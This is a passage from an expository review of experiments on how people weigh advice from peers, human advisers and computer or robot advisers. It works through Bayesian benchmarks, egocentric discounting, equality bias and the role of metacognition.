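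Fränken and colleagues also concluded that participants gave direct evidence too much weight and social evidence too little. The model counts evidence as test results, much as the mushroom model counts mushrooms. Participants started with the equivalent of 4 results but set their certainty as if they had seen 38. According to the model, three independent locals should have added about 210 results, but they added about 10. Participants' belief still moved to 67%, close to the model's 69%, so the shortfall was in how certain they became. That finding relies on people expressing certainty accurately with a slider they have just learned to use, and the locals were fictional.

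A larger follow-up provides less evidence that people account for dependencies between players. In *Naïve information aggregation in human social learning*, Fränken, Valentin and colleagues (2024) report three experiments with networks of several players, some artificial. A naive model that ignores these dependencies described most people's inferences best.

### Under-reaction without a peer

People also respond too little to evidence when no other person is involved. In Ward Edwards's experiments of the 1960s, people drew poker chips from a bag to find out what it mostly contained. He estimated that it took two to five observations to change their opinions as much as one should have. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel note a similar result among their own students, who were given six opinions but got the benefit of about two.

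Fehrler and Renerte (2020) used a very simple setting. One urn holds two light balls and one dark ball, the other holds two dark balls and one light ball, and the participant sees a single draw from one of them. If the ball is light, the chance that it came from the urn with more light balls is two in three. Up to 70% of participants answered 50-50, as if they had not seen the draw, and three successive experiments designed to help them learn made little difference.

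Conlon and colleagues' data allow a rough estimate of how much of people's underreaction to a partner's evidence also occurs with their own. When people guessed from their own first draws, the guess moved only 0.61 points for every point that a Bayesian's would have moved. In the first experiment, a Bayesian would add 0.72 to the guess for a red ball, while participants added 0.52 for one they drew themselves and 0.24 for one they heard about from a partner. The total shortfall for a partner's ball was therefore 0.48, of which 0.20, or about two fifths, also occurs with one's own evidence. Online, participants added 0.52 for their own ball and 0.43 for a partner's, so if the same benchmark holds there, about two thirds of the shortfall also occurs with one's own evidence.

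General under-reaction can't explain why participants gave their partner's draws less weight than their own. If they had clung to their first beliefs, they would have favoured the first set of draws. In Chennai, participants who drew both sets themselves gave more weight to the second, and those who learned their partner's draws first still gave them less weight.

The two failings can partly offset each other in a group. In *Learning Through Imitation* (2026), groups of eight guessed whether an urn held mostly red or mostly green balls, and every member saw all the draws. Groups whose members also saw one another's past guesses did better, even though those guesses contained no information beyond the draws. Participants who misjudge the draws may still recognise a sensible guess and copy it.

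People can give too much weight to others' information as well as to their own. Nei and Vorjohann (2026), in *Selecting into social learning*, found that uninformed people turned down useful information from their peers, while well-informed people blindly followed the crowd. Their follow-up experiment, which included a non-human source of information, suggests that people fail to consider the context in which their peers' information arose.

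## Repeated advice: how people learn whom to trust

Most participants in the experiments so far had no record of how often their peer had been right. Someone who gets advice from the same peer many times can build up such a record and use it to decide how much weight to give the peer's advice.

### Counting hits

Suppose each question has two possible answers and the peer is right at some unknown rate. If the participant starts out thinking every hit rate equally likely, Bayes' rule gives her the same beta curve as in the mushroom game, with right and wrong answers in place of blue and red mushrooms. Her estimate of the chance that his next answer is right is the mean of that curve:

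(right answers + 1) / (all answers + 2)

Suppose a woman starts with a uniform prior over a peer's hit rate, then sees him answer 8 of 10 questions correctly. Her estimate of his hit rate is 9/12, or 0.75. If he then makes a mistake, it falls to 9/13, or 0.69. That one mistake can change what she should do. Say the next question has two possible answers, she is 70% sure of hers, and he disagrees. With a hit rate of 0.75, his disagreement lowers her chance of being right to 44%, so she should switch. With 0.69, it lowers her chance only to 51%, so she should keep her answer.

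The same rule in terms of movement is

new estimate = old estimate + (result − old estimate) / (n + 3)

where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and n is the number of answers she had seen before. The steps shrink as n grows. After 100 answers, one more moves her estimate by less than a percentage point, which is sensible if the peer's hit rate never changes.

If his reliability does change, counting makes her adjust far too slowly. Suppose he is right on 80 of the first 100 questions and then starts misleading her, so that he is right only 20% of the time. If she keeps counting, her estimate takes about 100 more questions to fall to one half. If she instead moved her estimate a tenth of the way towards each result, it would take about seven. But with a steady 80% peer, this fixed step would make her estimate vary with a standard deviation of 9 points, compared with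 4 points if she had counted 100 answers. Ideally she would take small steps while the peer is steady and larger ones when he seems to be changing, but she has to work out from his answers which is happening.

### An adviser with changing motives

*Inferring on the Intentions of Others by Hierarchical Bayesian Learning* (Diaconescu, Mathys and colleagues, 2014) tested whether people do this. Sixteen pairs of men played face to face, one as the player and the other as his adviser. In each of 192 rounds, the player bet on whether blue or green would win a lottery. A pie chart showed him the true odds, which were 75:25, 65:35 or 55:45 in favour of one colour. The adviser had seen a hint that was right 80% of the time, and held up a blue or green card.

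The player gained a point for each correct bet, lost one for each mistake, and won a bonus if he finished above 65 points and a bigger one above 115. The adviser won a large bonus if the player finished between 35 and 50 points, and a smaller one if he finished between 95 and 110. The adviser therefore had a reason to help at first, to mislead once the player reached 35, and to help again if the player passed 50. The player knew that the adviser had his own incentives and that his intentions might change, but not what those incentives were.

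Afterwards, nine advisers said they had switched in this way, and their advice was right 74% of the time. Four had tried to help throughout and were right 85% of the time. Three had tried to confuse the player from the start and were right 56% of the time. They were the only ones to win the large bonus.

Diaconescu and colleagues describe the player's learning with a model that has three levels: whether the present advice is right, how helpful the adviser currently is, and how quickly his helpfulness changes, which they call volatility. A round goes like this:

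1. The player predicts from the adviser's current helpfulness how likely the advice is to be right, say 0.8.
2. The lottery result shows whether it was right. The prediction error is 0.2 if it was and −0.8 if it wasn't.
3. He changes his belief about the adviser's helpfulness by the error times a learning rate, which is higher when he is less certain about the adviser.
4. If the errors are larger than a steady adviser would produce, he raises his estimate of the volatility. This makes him less certain how helpful the adviser is now, so he learns faster in the next rounds.

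To place his bet, the player combines the advice with the chart:

chance that the advice is right = w × (adviser's estimated hit rate) + (1 − w) × (chart's odds for the colour he shows)

He usually bets on whichever colour this favours, but more erratically when he thinks the adviser's intentions are unstable.

Diaconescu and colleagues fitted twelve versions of the model and estimated what share of players each one describes. Versions that use both the advice and the chart described 87% of players, those that use only the advice 7%, and those that use only the chart 5%. The three-level model in which volatility also makes bets more erratic described 73%, and a rule with a fixed learning rate described 5%. This three-level model's estimates of trust matched the players' own ratings of their adviser, given eight times during the game, while the fixed-rate estimates did not. The shares are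 rough because there were only 16 players, but the ranking was the same under three methods of fitting.

The average weight on the advice, w, was 0.39, significantly below 0.5, so players relied more on the displayed odds. This discount comes on top of any distrust of the adviser, because his estimated hit rate already allows for his mistakes. It matters when the two sources conflict. If the chart gives the adviser's colour only a 25% chance and he is right 80% of the time, the weighted average is 0.46 and the player bets against him. Bayes' rule instead multiplies the odds, 1/3 by 4, which gives the adviser's colour a 57% chance. Every version of the model that used both sources took a weighted average, so comparing them can't show whether some players multiplied the odds.

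Players bet correctly 73% of the time. Following the chart alone would have given about 65%, so the advice helped. But the advice was right 74% of the time, so players would have done as well on average by always following it, assuming the advisers had kept advising the same way.

Players may lean on the chart partly because its odds are certain, whereas they have to guess the adviser's reliability. A control task suggests that they strongly dislike this guessing. In that task, a blindfolded adviser drew his card from one of six decks, each of which was right either 80% or 20% of the time. Players could see which deck he used, so someone who had learned all six could have bet correctly 80% of the time by betting against the decks that were usually wrong. Players bet correctly only 64% of the time, about what the chart alone offers, and gave the advice a weight of only 0.28.

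### Learning without feedback

Players learned from the lottery result after every round whether the advice had been right, but people often have to judge a peer without finding out the answer. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2019) suggest that people then use their own confidence in place of the answer. If a participant is almost certain and a peer disagrees, the peer is probably wrong and she should trust him less, but if she was guessing, his disagreement gives her almost no information about him.

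In this version of the rule, when a person is 95% sure of her answer, a peer who agrees with it gets credit for 0.95 of a hit, and one who disagrees gets 0.05. When she is 55% sure, the credits are 0.55 and 0.45. Her trust in a peer is his average credit.

A cruder rule would count the peer as right whenever he agrees with the judge. If the judge is right on 70% of two-option questions and the peer is independently right on 80%, they agree on 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 62%, of the questions. A peer who is right 60% of the time agrees with the judge on 54%. Counting agreements therefore ranks the two peers correctly but underestimates the accuracy of both, which may be one source of egocentric discounting.

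Using her confidence doesn't remove this underrating, but it makes learning quicker. Suppose she is 90% sure on half the questions and guesses on the rest. Even a very good peer agrees with only half her guesses, as a bad one does, so those questions only add noise. By ignoring them, she can tell the two peers apart in about half as many questions. The rule depends on her confidence tracking her accuracy. It would have worked badly for Moussaïd and colleagues' participants, whose confidence in general-knowledge answers had almost no relation to their errors.

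Pescetelli and Yeung tested the rule with the two-box dot task described earlier, in which participants were right about 70% of the time. Virtual advisers then gave their opinion, and participants could revise their answer and their confidence. Half the participants heard after each trial whether their final answer was right.

In the first experiment, 23 people received feedback and 23 did not. The four advisers' errors were independent of the participant's. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two 60%. At each level of accuracy, one adviser was always right when she said she was sure, while the other's confidence was unrelated to her accuracy. Participants trusted the more accurate advisers more and changed their confidence more after hearing from them. The same was true of advisers whose confidence was informative. These effects did not differ reliably between the groups, but with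 groups this small, a modest difference could have gone unnoticed. In the group without feedback, the trust ratings alone fell just short of significance.

In the second experiment, advisers' errors were no longer independent of the participant's. Pescetelli and Yeung set how often each adviser agreed when the participant was right and when she was wrong, so that accuracy and agreement varied separately. The last two columns of the table come from applying Bayes' rule to those rates, for a participant who is 70% likely to be right before hearing the adviser.

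| Adviser's accuracy | Agreement with the participant | Chance she is right if the adviser agrees | Chance she is right if the adviser disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 81% | 25% |
| 80% | 60% | 92% | 38% |
| 60% | 80% | 69% | 75% |
| 60% | 60% | 75% | 63% |

The adviser in the third row shares the participant's errors. She agrees slightly more often when the participant is wrong than when the participant is right, so her agreement is, if anything, weak evidence that the participant is wrong. The adviser in the second row agrees less often but is far more useful.

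Without feedback, participants gave higher trust ratings to advisers who agreed with them more often, regardless of the advisers' accuracy, but accuracy did have a small effect on how much participants changed their confidence. The confidence rule predicts this effect because people tend to be surer when they are right. With feedback, accuracy mattered much more, but participants still preferred advisers who agreed with them.

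The third experiment isolated the effect of the participant's confidence. Its three advisers were all 70% accurate and agreed with the participant equally often overall. When the participant was right, one adviser agreed 80% of the time if the participant was confident and 60% if the participant was unsure, another did the reverse, and the third agreed 70% of the time regardless. A participant who only counted agreements couldn't tell the advisers apart, but the confidence rule favours the one who agrees more often when the participant is confident.

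As predicted, participants without feedback most trusted the adviser who agreed with them when they were sure. They trusted this adviser significantly more than the one who agreed at a constant rate, but not significantly more than the one who agreed when they were unsure, whom the rule predicts they should trust least. With feedback the order reversed, and participants most trusted the adviser who agreed when they were unsure. That preference is reasonable, since someone who is already sure gains little from agreement.

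Pescetelli and Yeung then simulated two groups of equally accurate agents with opposite leanings. Without feedback, agents came to trust members of their own group more. When they also chose advisers based on trust and seldom learned the right answer, each group's leaning grew more extreme. Martins's simulated people split into camps for a similar reason, but they judged each other by how far apart their opinions were.

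### Partners who differ only in name

In *Social influence under uncertainty in interaction with peers, robots and computers* (Zonca, Folsø and Sciutti, 2021), 75 participants saw two dots flash on a line and marked off the same distance on a touch screen. They then saw a partner's answer and chose a final answer anywhere between that and their own. One group believed the partner was another participant, one a humanoid robot and one a computer, but the same algorithm produced the partner's answers in all three groups. Nobody learned the true distances, so participants could compare the partner's answers only with their own.

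| Supposed partner | Weight on the partner | Own accuracy, rated 1–10 | Partner's accuracy, rated 1–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.23 | 6.2 | 5.5 |
| Computer | 0.26 | 6.3 | 5.5 |
| Robot | 0.35 | 6.4 | 6.2 |

The partner's average error was 10% of the length and the participants' was about 20%, so the precision formula gives the partner a weight of 0.8. After 66 trials, participants still rated him no better than themselves.

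Participants couldn't tell whose error was larger just from the gap between their estimate and the partner's. They mostly blamed the partner. In all three groups, they gave the partner's estimate less weight as the gap grew, and this drop was steepest with the computer and only slight with the supposed person. But with errors of this size, about four fifths of an average gap came from the participant's own error.

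The robot's advantage was largest at the start and shrank as the task went on, which suggests that people expected a robot to be good at measuring and then adjusted a little. But the robot's greeting may account for some of the extra weight. It turned to participants, waved, introduced itself and said they would play a game together, while the other groups never met their partners.

### Expecting too much of advisers

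Participants can also start with too high an opinion of a peer. In Leong and Zaki's *Unrealistic Optimism in Advice Taking* (2017), 26 people watched three financial advisers predict whether a made-up stock would rise or fall. The advisers were right 75%, 50% and 25% of the time. Before each prediction, participants bet on whether it would be right, then saw the result. They bet on the advisers more often than the advisers' records justified, even though they saw 36 predictions from each.

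Leong and Zaki explained the bets with a learning model in which people begin with optimistic expectations and give more weight to results that fit what they already believe. In a simplified example with made-up numbers, a participant starts as if she had already seen an adviser get 8 of 10 predictions right, then watches him get 18 of 36 right. If she counts every result, she estimates his hit rate at 26/46, or 57%. If she blames bad luck for half the mistakes she sees and ignores them, she estimates 26/37, or 70%. Over many more predictions at the same hit rate, the effect of her optimistic start would fade, but her estimate would approach 67% if she kept ignoring half his mistakes.

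In the second experiment, Leong and Zaki changed what participants expected by giving them false information about the advisers. Participants whose expectations were about right no longer showed the bias. In the third, one group rated the advisers with one to five stars, and a new group saw the average ratings before starting. Seeing the ratings made the optimism worse, because the new participants started from the first group's inflated opinions.

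These results seem to contradict egocentric discounting, but the task differs from ordinary estimation tasks in two ways. Participants bet on the adviser without first giving their own answer, so they had none to defend. Two of the three advisers were also no better than a coin toss, so any trust in them was too much. In ordinary estimation tasks, people usually give a peer's opinion too little weight, so the same moderate trust looks like discounting.

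### Pairs of unequal skill

People working in pairs sometimes give a weaker partner too much say. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* describes an experiment in which two people each made a private judgment about a briefly shown image and, if they disagreed, negotiated a joint answer. Pairs of similar skill outperformed their better member, but pairs of very different skill did not.

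Mahmoodi and colleagues (2015), in *Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures*, found that partners in Denmark, Iran and China gave each other's opinions nearly equal weight however much their skill differed, even when they received explicit feedback about the difference or earned money for joint accuracy. As a result, the better members gave their partner's opinion too much weight and the worse members gave it too little. In Medical Xpress' *Assumptions of equality lead to poorer group decisions* (2015), Bahrami, one of the researchers, gives the example of housemates choosing a utility supplier. They are likely to weigh each other's views equally, although they might do better to give more weight to someone who knows far more about money.

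The worse member listens too little to someone better, which looks like ordinary egocentric discounting. The better member listens too much to someone worse, which egocentric discounting would not predict. Mahmoodi and colleagues call this pattern equality bias. Equality bias and egocentric discounting are compatible if people adjust their weights too little for differences in skill and also shift every weight somewhat toward their own opinion.

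The pair experiments suggest one reason the adjustment could be too small. Partners seem to tell each other how sure they are, which combines what they saw with how reliable their eyesight is, and the listener can't separate the two. Each person in effect reports an estimate divided by its standard deviation. If the pair adds up these reports, each estimate is weighted in proportion to the inverse of its standard deviation instead of the inverse of its variance, so in the earlier notation the weight on the partner is s/(s + t). The last column of the table reduces that weight by a quarter, an arbitrary amount, to represent egocentric discounting.

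| Own standard deviation | Partner's standard deviation | Precision formula | Adding up reports | Adding up reports, less a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

A person who followed the last column would give too little weight to an equal partner's opinion, as people do in estimation tasks, far too little to a better partner's, and too much to a worse partner's. Mahmoodi and colleagues' participants made the same two errors with better and worse partners. Adding up reports also explains why very unequal pairs do badly. A pair does worse than its better member when one member's standard deviation is more than about 2.4 times the other's.

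Hormones seem to change how much people favour their own opinions. *Oxytocin Effect on Collective Decision Making* describes an earlier experiment with the same task in which participants received testosterone. Both the better and the worse members of each pair became more egocentric. This corrected the better members' tendency to give their own opinions too little weight, but the pairs gained less from working together than before.

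Other explanations of equality bias are social. *Making better decisions in groups*, a review, suggests that treating everyone as equal may avoid conflict or spread responsibility for a hard decision. It adds that members of small groups match each other's displays of confidence, which hides differences in skill. These motives probably matter when two people must agree on one answer. They can't be the whole explanation, because Love and colleagues' participants made the same two mistakes with a computer program, where they had no need to be polite.

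## Seven artificial advisers: how close people come to the best use of advice

Love and colleagues' participants gave an accurate program far less weight than it should get under the precision formula. But the formula uses only the average size of each side's errors. A participant often also knows that she is surer on some questions than on others, and a peer may tell her how sure he is. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026) works out the best use of all this information on every trial and compares it with what people did.

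In their task, dots moved inside a circle on a screen for half a second. Between 30% and 60% of the dots moved in the same direction, and the rest jumped at random. The participant marked the shared direction and stated the probability, from 0 to 100%, that she was within 10 degrees of it. Next she saw an adviser's direction and confidence beside her own, marked a final direction, and learned the true one. She could earn up to €5 for accurate first answers, €5 for accurate final answers and €5 for confidence ratings that tracked her accuracy.

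Participants knew that their advisers were computer programs. Each participant had seven, built from her own record so far, and spent 54 trials with each. One adviser was 20 percentage points more accurate than she was, and another was 20 points less accurate. Two more matched her accuracy, but their average confidence was 20 points above or below hers. Another two matched her accuracy and average confidence but differed in whether their confidence was a good guide to when they were right. The seventh matched her on all of these measures. The analysis covers 89 people, 46 in a first experiment and 43 in a second.

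### Confidence that tracks accuracy

Metacognitive sensitivity is how well someone's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, distinguish it from metacognitive bias, the general tendency to give high or low confidence ratings. Someone who is right 70% of the time and always claims to be 70% sure has no bias, but their ratings don't indicate which answers to trust.

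Zonca and colleagues measured sensitivity as the correlation, across trials, between confidence and being right. It was about 0.7 for the adviser with informative confidence, 0 for the one with uninformative confidence, and 0.23 for the average participant. Suppose someone is right on 45% of trials and feels sure on half of them. With a correlation of 0.7, she is right on 80% of the trials where she feels sure and 10% of the others. With a correlation of 0.23, she is right on 56% and 34%.

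An adviser with informative confidence can therefore be very useful even if it is no more accurate than the participant. If she adopts its answer when it is sure and otherwise keeps her own, she is right on about 62% of trials instead of 45%. (This assumes that her own chance is still 45% when the adviser is unsure. It is probably lower, because both of them find the same trials hard.)

The correlation is an imperfect measure. Fleming and Lau point out that it depends on bias, since a very modest person who rates everything low has ratings that can't vary much. It also depends on how hard the task is, since someone who is only guessing can't tell her right answers from her wrong ones.

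*Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) used a different measure, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. This chance is 50% when confidence is uninformative. The 110 participants watched coloured dots for three seconds and chose the most common of four colours. They then saw a program's answer and confidence, could change their own answer, and then learned the correct answer. Each person worked with one of five programs for 100 trials. Before advice, participants were right 55% of the time.

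| Program's accuracy | Chance that a right answer has the higher confidence | Participants' final accuracy | Accuracy from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 50% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 76% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 89% | 73% | 76% |
| 66% | 99% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 99% | 78% | 77% |

The last column applies Li and Steyvers's formula to someone who has a 55% chance of being right on each trial and adopts the program's answer whenever the program's confidence implies that its answer is more likely to be right than their own. Participants came within about four percentage points of these figures. The program in the last row was no more accurate than the participants, yet it helped them more than three programs that were right on 66% of trials. The best accuracy participants could have reached was somewhat higher than the formula gives, because people have some idea of when they are right themselves.

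### Working out the best answer

Zonca and colleagues calculated their benchmark with a Bayesian network, a model that links uncertain quantities by the probabilities with which they influence each other. The network contains the three traits of each side (accuracy, average confidence and metacognitive sensitivity), the difficulty of the trial, the true direction, and the four numbers that the participant sees. It begins by treating all levels of each trait as equally likely. On each trial it goes through these steps:

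1. It receives both directions and both confidence ratings.
2. For every possible true direction, it calculates how probable those four numbers would be, given what it has learned about both sides so far.
3. It turns the result into a probability distribution over directions and takes the centre as the best final answer.
4. It receives the true direction, just as the participant does, and updates its estimates of the traits.

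What it has learned about the participant carries over from one adviser to the next, while its estimates of the adviser start afresh.

If all errors followed bell curves, this would be the precision formula with standard deviations that change from trial to trial. Suppose the participant's standard deviation is 20 degrees, and the adviser's is 10 degrees when its confidence is high and 40 when its confidence is low. The best weight on the adviser is then 0.8 on high-confidence trials and 0.2 on low-confidence trials. Someone who learned only the average weight, 0.5, and used it every time would have an error variance 56% higher than necessary on both kinds of trial.

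### What people gained and what they missed

In the first experiment, participants learned about the advisers only from the feedback. Advice raised their accuracy from 42% to 51%, averaged over the seven advisers, and no adviser made them significantly worse. The next table shows how many points their final accuracy was below the benchmark's.

| Adviser | Shortfall, first experiment | Shortfall, second experiment |
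|---|---|---|
| 20 points more accurate | 12 | 10 |
| Informative confidence | 8 | 6 |
| Copy of the participant | 4 | 4 |
| 20 points less confident | 4 | not significant |
| 20 points more confident | 3 (not significant) | not significant |
| 20 points less accurate | 1 (not significant) | not significant |
| Uninformative confidence | 0 | not significant |

The average shortfall in the first experiment is about 4.6 points, so people obtained roughly two thirds of the gain that was available. (Zonca and colleagues say that an average of 13% in accuracy gains went unrealised, which is hard to reconcile with these seven figures.)

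The two best advisers produced the largest gains, 16 and 11 points, and also the largest shortfalls. With the more accurate of the two, participants ended 6 points below the adviser, while the benchmark network ended 6 points above it. Zonca and colleagues conclude that combining one's own judgment with the advice beats delegating, even when the adviser is the better judge. That is true of their network, but participants with this adviser would have done better to copy all its answers.

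Pairs of people with very unequal ability also do worse than their better member would alone. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* suggests a reason, but that reason can't apply here because the screen showed the adviser's direction and confidence separately.

### Accuracy and average confidence

Participants gave the advisers an average weight of 0.36, close to Bailey and colleagues' figure for an unknown peer. The advisers were on average as accurate as the participants, so the weight should have been about 0.5.

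Zonca and colleagues fitted regressions to the participants' weights and to the benchmark's. For an adviser with the same traits as the participant, the regressions give a weight of 0.37 for people and 0.53 for the benchmark. The table shows how much each weight changes when the adviser's traits differ from the participant's.

| Change in the adviser | Change in participants' weight | Change in the benchmark's weight |
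|---|---|---|
| 20 points more accurate | +0.06 | +0.17 |
| 20 points more confident on average | +0.06 | +0.03 |
| 20 points more confident than usual, on this trial | +0.10 | +0.14 |

Participants gave an adviser as much extra weight for being generally more confident as for being more accurate by the same number of points. Accuracy should have counted about six times as much as confidence.

These weights explain most of the pattern in the shortfalls if the loss in accuracy grows with the square of the error in the weight, as it does with squared errors. With the copy, participants' weight was 0.16 too low and they lost 4 points of accuracy. With the more accurate adviser, it was 0.27 too low, which should reduce accuracy almost three times as much, and they lost 12 points. The less accurate adviser's advice deserved a weight of only about 0.36, so participants' usual discounting was nearly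 right and they lost 1 point. The rule doesn't work for the two advisers that differed in how informative their confidence was, because accuracy with them depends on which trials get the weight as well as on the average weight.

### Correcting for an overconfident adviser

People respond too strongly to an adviser's average confidence because they only partly correct for it. A participant who has watched an adviser for a while can learn that it is usually 80% sure, so a rating of 90% is only a little above normal. Zonca and colleagues' regressions allow a rough calculation of how far people made this correction. If an adviser's average confidence is 20 points above a participant's and she takes its ratings at face value, the weight she gives its advice rises by 0.10. Participants cancelled about 45% of this rise, while the benchmark cancelled about 80% of its own.

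Participants were far too confident. In the first experiment, their confidence ratings averaged 69% and their accuracy was 46%. An adviser whose ratings were 20 points lower, at about 49%, was therefore close to its true accuracy, yet participants gave it less weight than they gave the copy. People who compare confidence without correcting for how confident each person usually is will listen to whoever overstates it most. Moussaïd and colleagues' decision tree has the same weakness.

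Participants used their own confidence nearly as much as the benchmark did (a shortfall in slope of 0.05), but they used the adviser's trial-by-trial confidence much less (a shortfall of 0.37). In the mushroom game, by contrast, people responded more to the peer's confidence than to the amount of their own evidence. One possible reason is that the mushroom game measured a person's certainty by the size of the sample she had seen, whose value people underrated, while the dot task measured it by how sure she felt.

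Participants responded more to an adviser's confidence when it was a better guide than their own, but the increase was only about a third of what it should have been. As a result, they compromised with the informative adviser on many trials where its high confidence was a good reason to adopt its answer.

### Telling participants what they need to know

People may have underused the good advisers because they hadn't noticed how good they were. After each block of trials, participants estimated their own accuracy and the adviser's. They correctly judged one adviser to be more accurate than themselves and the other less accurate, but they estimated the gaps at 10 and 6 points when both were 20. They also rated the advisers with informative and uninformative confidence about the same on how informative their confidence was, although the correlation was 0.7 for one and 0 for the other.

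Zonca and colleagues conclude from these estimates that ignorance can't fully explain the shortfall, but the estimates alone are weak evidence for this. At the benchmark's rate, an adviser that seems 10 points more accurate should get about 0.09 more weight, and participants gave it 0.06 more. Most of their weak response to accuracy could therefore come from underrating how much the advisers differed in accuracy.

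The second experiment tests this much better. Before each block, participants saw their own accuracy and average confidence as percentages, next to those of the coming adviser. A graph showed how the participant's and the adviser's confidence ratings were distributed for right and wrong answers. The experimenters explained how to read the graph, but not how much weight to give advice based on these traits. Participants still got feedback after every trial, and afterwards they could tell the advisers apart on all three traits.

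Participants' average weight was 0.35, almost the same as before. Accuracy rose from 43% to 53%. The gain from the adviser with informative confidence grew from 11 points to 15, and participants followed advisers somewhat better on trials where the adviser was more confident than they were. But their weights were no closer to the benchmark's overall. They still responded too little to accuracy and too much to average confidence, and their final accuracy was still below the more accurate adviser's, this time by 4 points.

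People can evidently know an adviser's traits without knowing how to use them. Zonca and colleagues describe two errors. One is egocentric discounting, which lowers the weight people give every adviser. The other is that people fail to apply their general knowledge of an adviser to a particular decision, so the weight changes too little from one adviser or trial to the next. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) compares the second error to telling oneself too often that the expert knows more in general but is wrong this time.

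That comparison fits only part of the evidence. When Love and colleagues' program gave a poor recommendation after a run of excellent ones, participants gave that recommendation a weight of 0.50, compared with 0.59 on the trial before. Their general trust in the program carried over, even though the recommended number must often have looked odd. People may adjust too little to both good and bad news about an adviser. Zonca and colleagues also allow for this, and relate it to a wider finding in economics that people respond weakly to information that is hard to process.

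### Who uses advice well

Participants differed a great deal. Zonca and colleagues scored each person by how far her weights were, on average, from the benchmark's, and divided the group into thirds. The closest third gained 13 points of accuracy from advice on average, and gained 7 even from the less accurate adviser. The furthest third gained between 0 and 2 points from most advisers and lost 4 with the less accurate one. The comparison is partly circular, since people whose answers are close to the best possible ones also tend to be right.

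The link with metacognition is a better result. Zonca and colleagues measured metacognition on the first answers, before any advice. People whose confidence tracked their accuracy more closely had weights closer to the benchmark's, and overconfident people had weights further from it. Overconfident people also discounted advice more and made less use of the adviser's accuracy and confidence. The network's calculations already allow for each person's metacognitive sensitivity, so less informative confidence ratings alone do not explain the greater distance from the benchmark.

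Less accurate participants tended to be more overconfident and to have less informative confidence. Zonca and colleagues call this combination a triple burden, because the people who most need advice are also the worst at using it. The correlations don't show that poor metacognition causes poor use of advice. Someone who is tired or bored might give worse first answers, rate their confidence carelessly and pay little attention to the adviser. The link between metacognition and use of advice remained when Zonca and colleagues controlled for accuracy, which weakens this explanation without excluding it. *Skill and self-knowledge* reports that less skilled people had poorer insight into their own performance on movement and memory tasks, but that this did not cause their inflated opinion of themselves.

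It is also unclear whether the differences would last. In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, Rahnev (2025) tested 17 measures on six large datasets. Most gave inconsistent scores for the same person on different occasions, though scores within an occasion agreed very closely. Many also depended strongly on how well people did the task. Zonca and colleagues repeated their analysis with two other measures, including one designed to be independent of task performance, and got the same result. But a person's score may still describe her state during those sessions better than a lasting ability.

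### How good is the benchmark?

Before the experiment, Zonca and colleagues trained the network on 7,680 simulated agents that varied widely in accuracy, confidence and sensitivity. The same algorithm generated the advisers, so the network had already learned how large their errors tend to be and how those errors relate to confidence. It only had to identify which kind of adviser it was facing. Participants had to learn all of this from experience, and even in the second experiment they read only a summary. This difference explains some of their shortfall. The researchers also acknowledge that the benchmark ignores mental effort.

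People also fell short of a less demanding standard. Copying the more accurate adviser on every trial takes no calculation and would have closed half the gap in the first experiment. Adopting the informative adviser's answer when it was sure might have earned much of the remaining gain.

The scoring raises a more technical problem. Participants earned money for each answer within 10 degrees of the truth, and nothing for a miss, whether by 11 degrees or 90. This changes the best answer when the two estimates are far apart. Suppose the participant and the adviser are each equally likely to have seen the motion, with errors that have a standard deviation of 8 degrees, or to have guessed. The participant marks 0 degrees and the adviser 60. They can't both have seen it, so it is equally likely that only she did, that only the adviser did, or that neither did. She has a 28% chance of earning money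 if she stays at 0 or adopts 60, but a 2% chance if she compromises at 30.

On such a trial, keeping one's own answer is as good as adopting the adviser's, so a participant who always kept hers would have an average weight of 0 and lose nothing. An average below 0.5 is therefore weaker evidence of egocentric discounting here than in tasks where payment depends on the size of the error. The loss of accuracy is firmer evidence that people made mistakes. It may even understate them, because Zonca and colleagues took the centre of the network's probability distribution as the best answer. When the distribution has two peaks, as in this example, the centre can be a poor choice, and a benchmark that picked the higher peak would score better.

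Participants read that a random answer had an 11% chance of being a hit, but 10 degrees either side of the correct direction covers only 5.6% of a circle. Either the target zone was wider than described or the dots didn't move in every direction. This shouldn't affect the comparison between participants and the benchmark if the same zone applied to both.

### Advisers without motives

Participants knew that the advisers were programs with fixed habits, so they had no reason to suspect them of lying or to care about their feelings. Mahmoodi, Bahrami and Mehring (2018), in *Reciprocity of social influence*, showed that such motives matter with human partners. Their participants estimated where a dot had appeared, saw a partner's estimate, and took turns with the partner at revising. People gave more weight to a partner who had taken their advice, though all the partners were equally accurate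 and participants rated them so. The effect disappeared when participants believed that the partner was a computer. They also gave the computer more weight overall (0.42) than the supposed person (0.34).

Social concerns can still affect how people respond to a robot adviser. *The role of reciprocity in human-robot social influence* (Zonca, Folsø and Sciutti, 2021) reports that participants lost confidence in a humanoid robot's competence when it followed their advice, but were unwilling to show the robot this.

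Even without these social motives, participants in the seven-adviser experiments gave good advice too little weight, just as people in the urn experiments underused evidence they had no reason to distrust. *Reliable sources*, a summary of work by Trudel and colleagues, reports that people who believed a source was human formed more stable opinions of its reliability and changed them less when new evidence contradicted them, perhaps because they expect people to be more consistent. Someone who already adjusts too little to a program's record might therefore adjust even less to a colleague's and make larger errors.

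## Several peers at once: scattered estimates and majorities

In most of the experiments so far, a participant heard from one peer at a time. When several peers answer the same question, she also has to decide how to interpret their disagreements with each other.

The precision formula needs only a small extension. Suppose the participant's errors have a standard deviation of s, and each of n peers has independent errors with a standard deviation of t. Every estimate still counts in proportion to its precision, so the weight on the mean of the peers' estimates is

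ns² / (ns² + t²)

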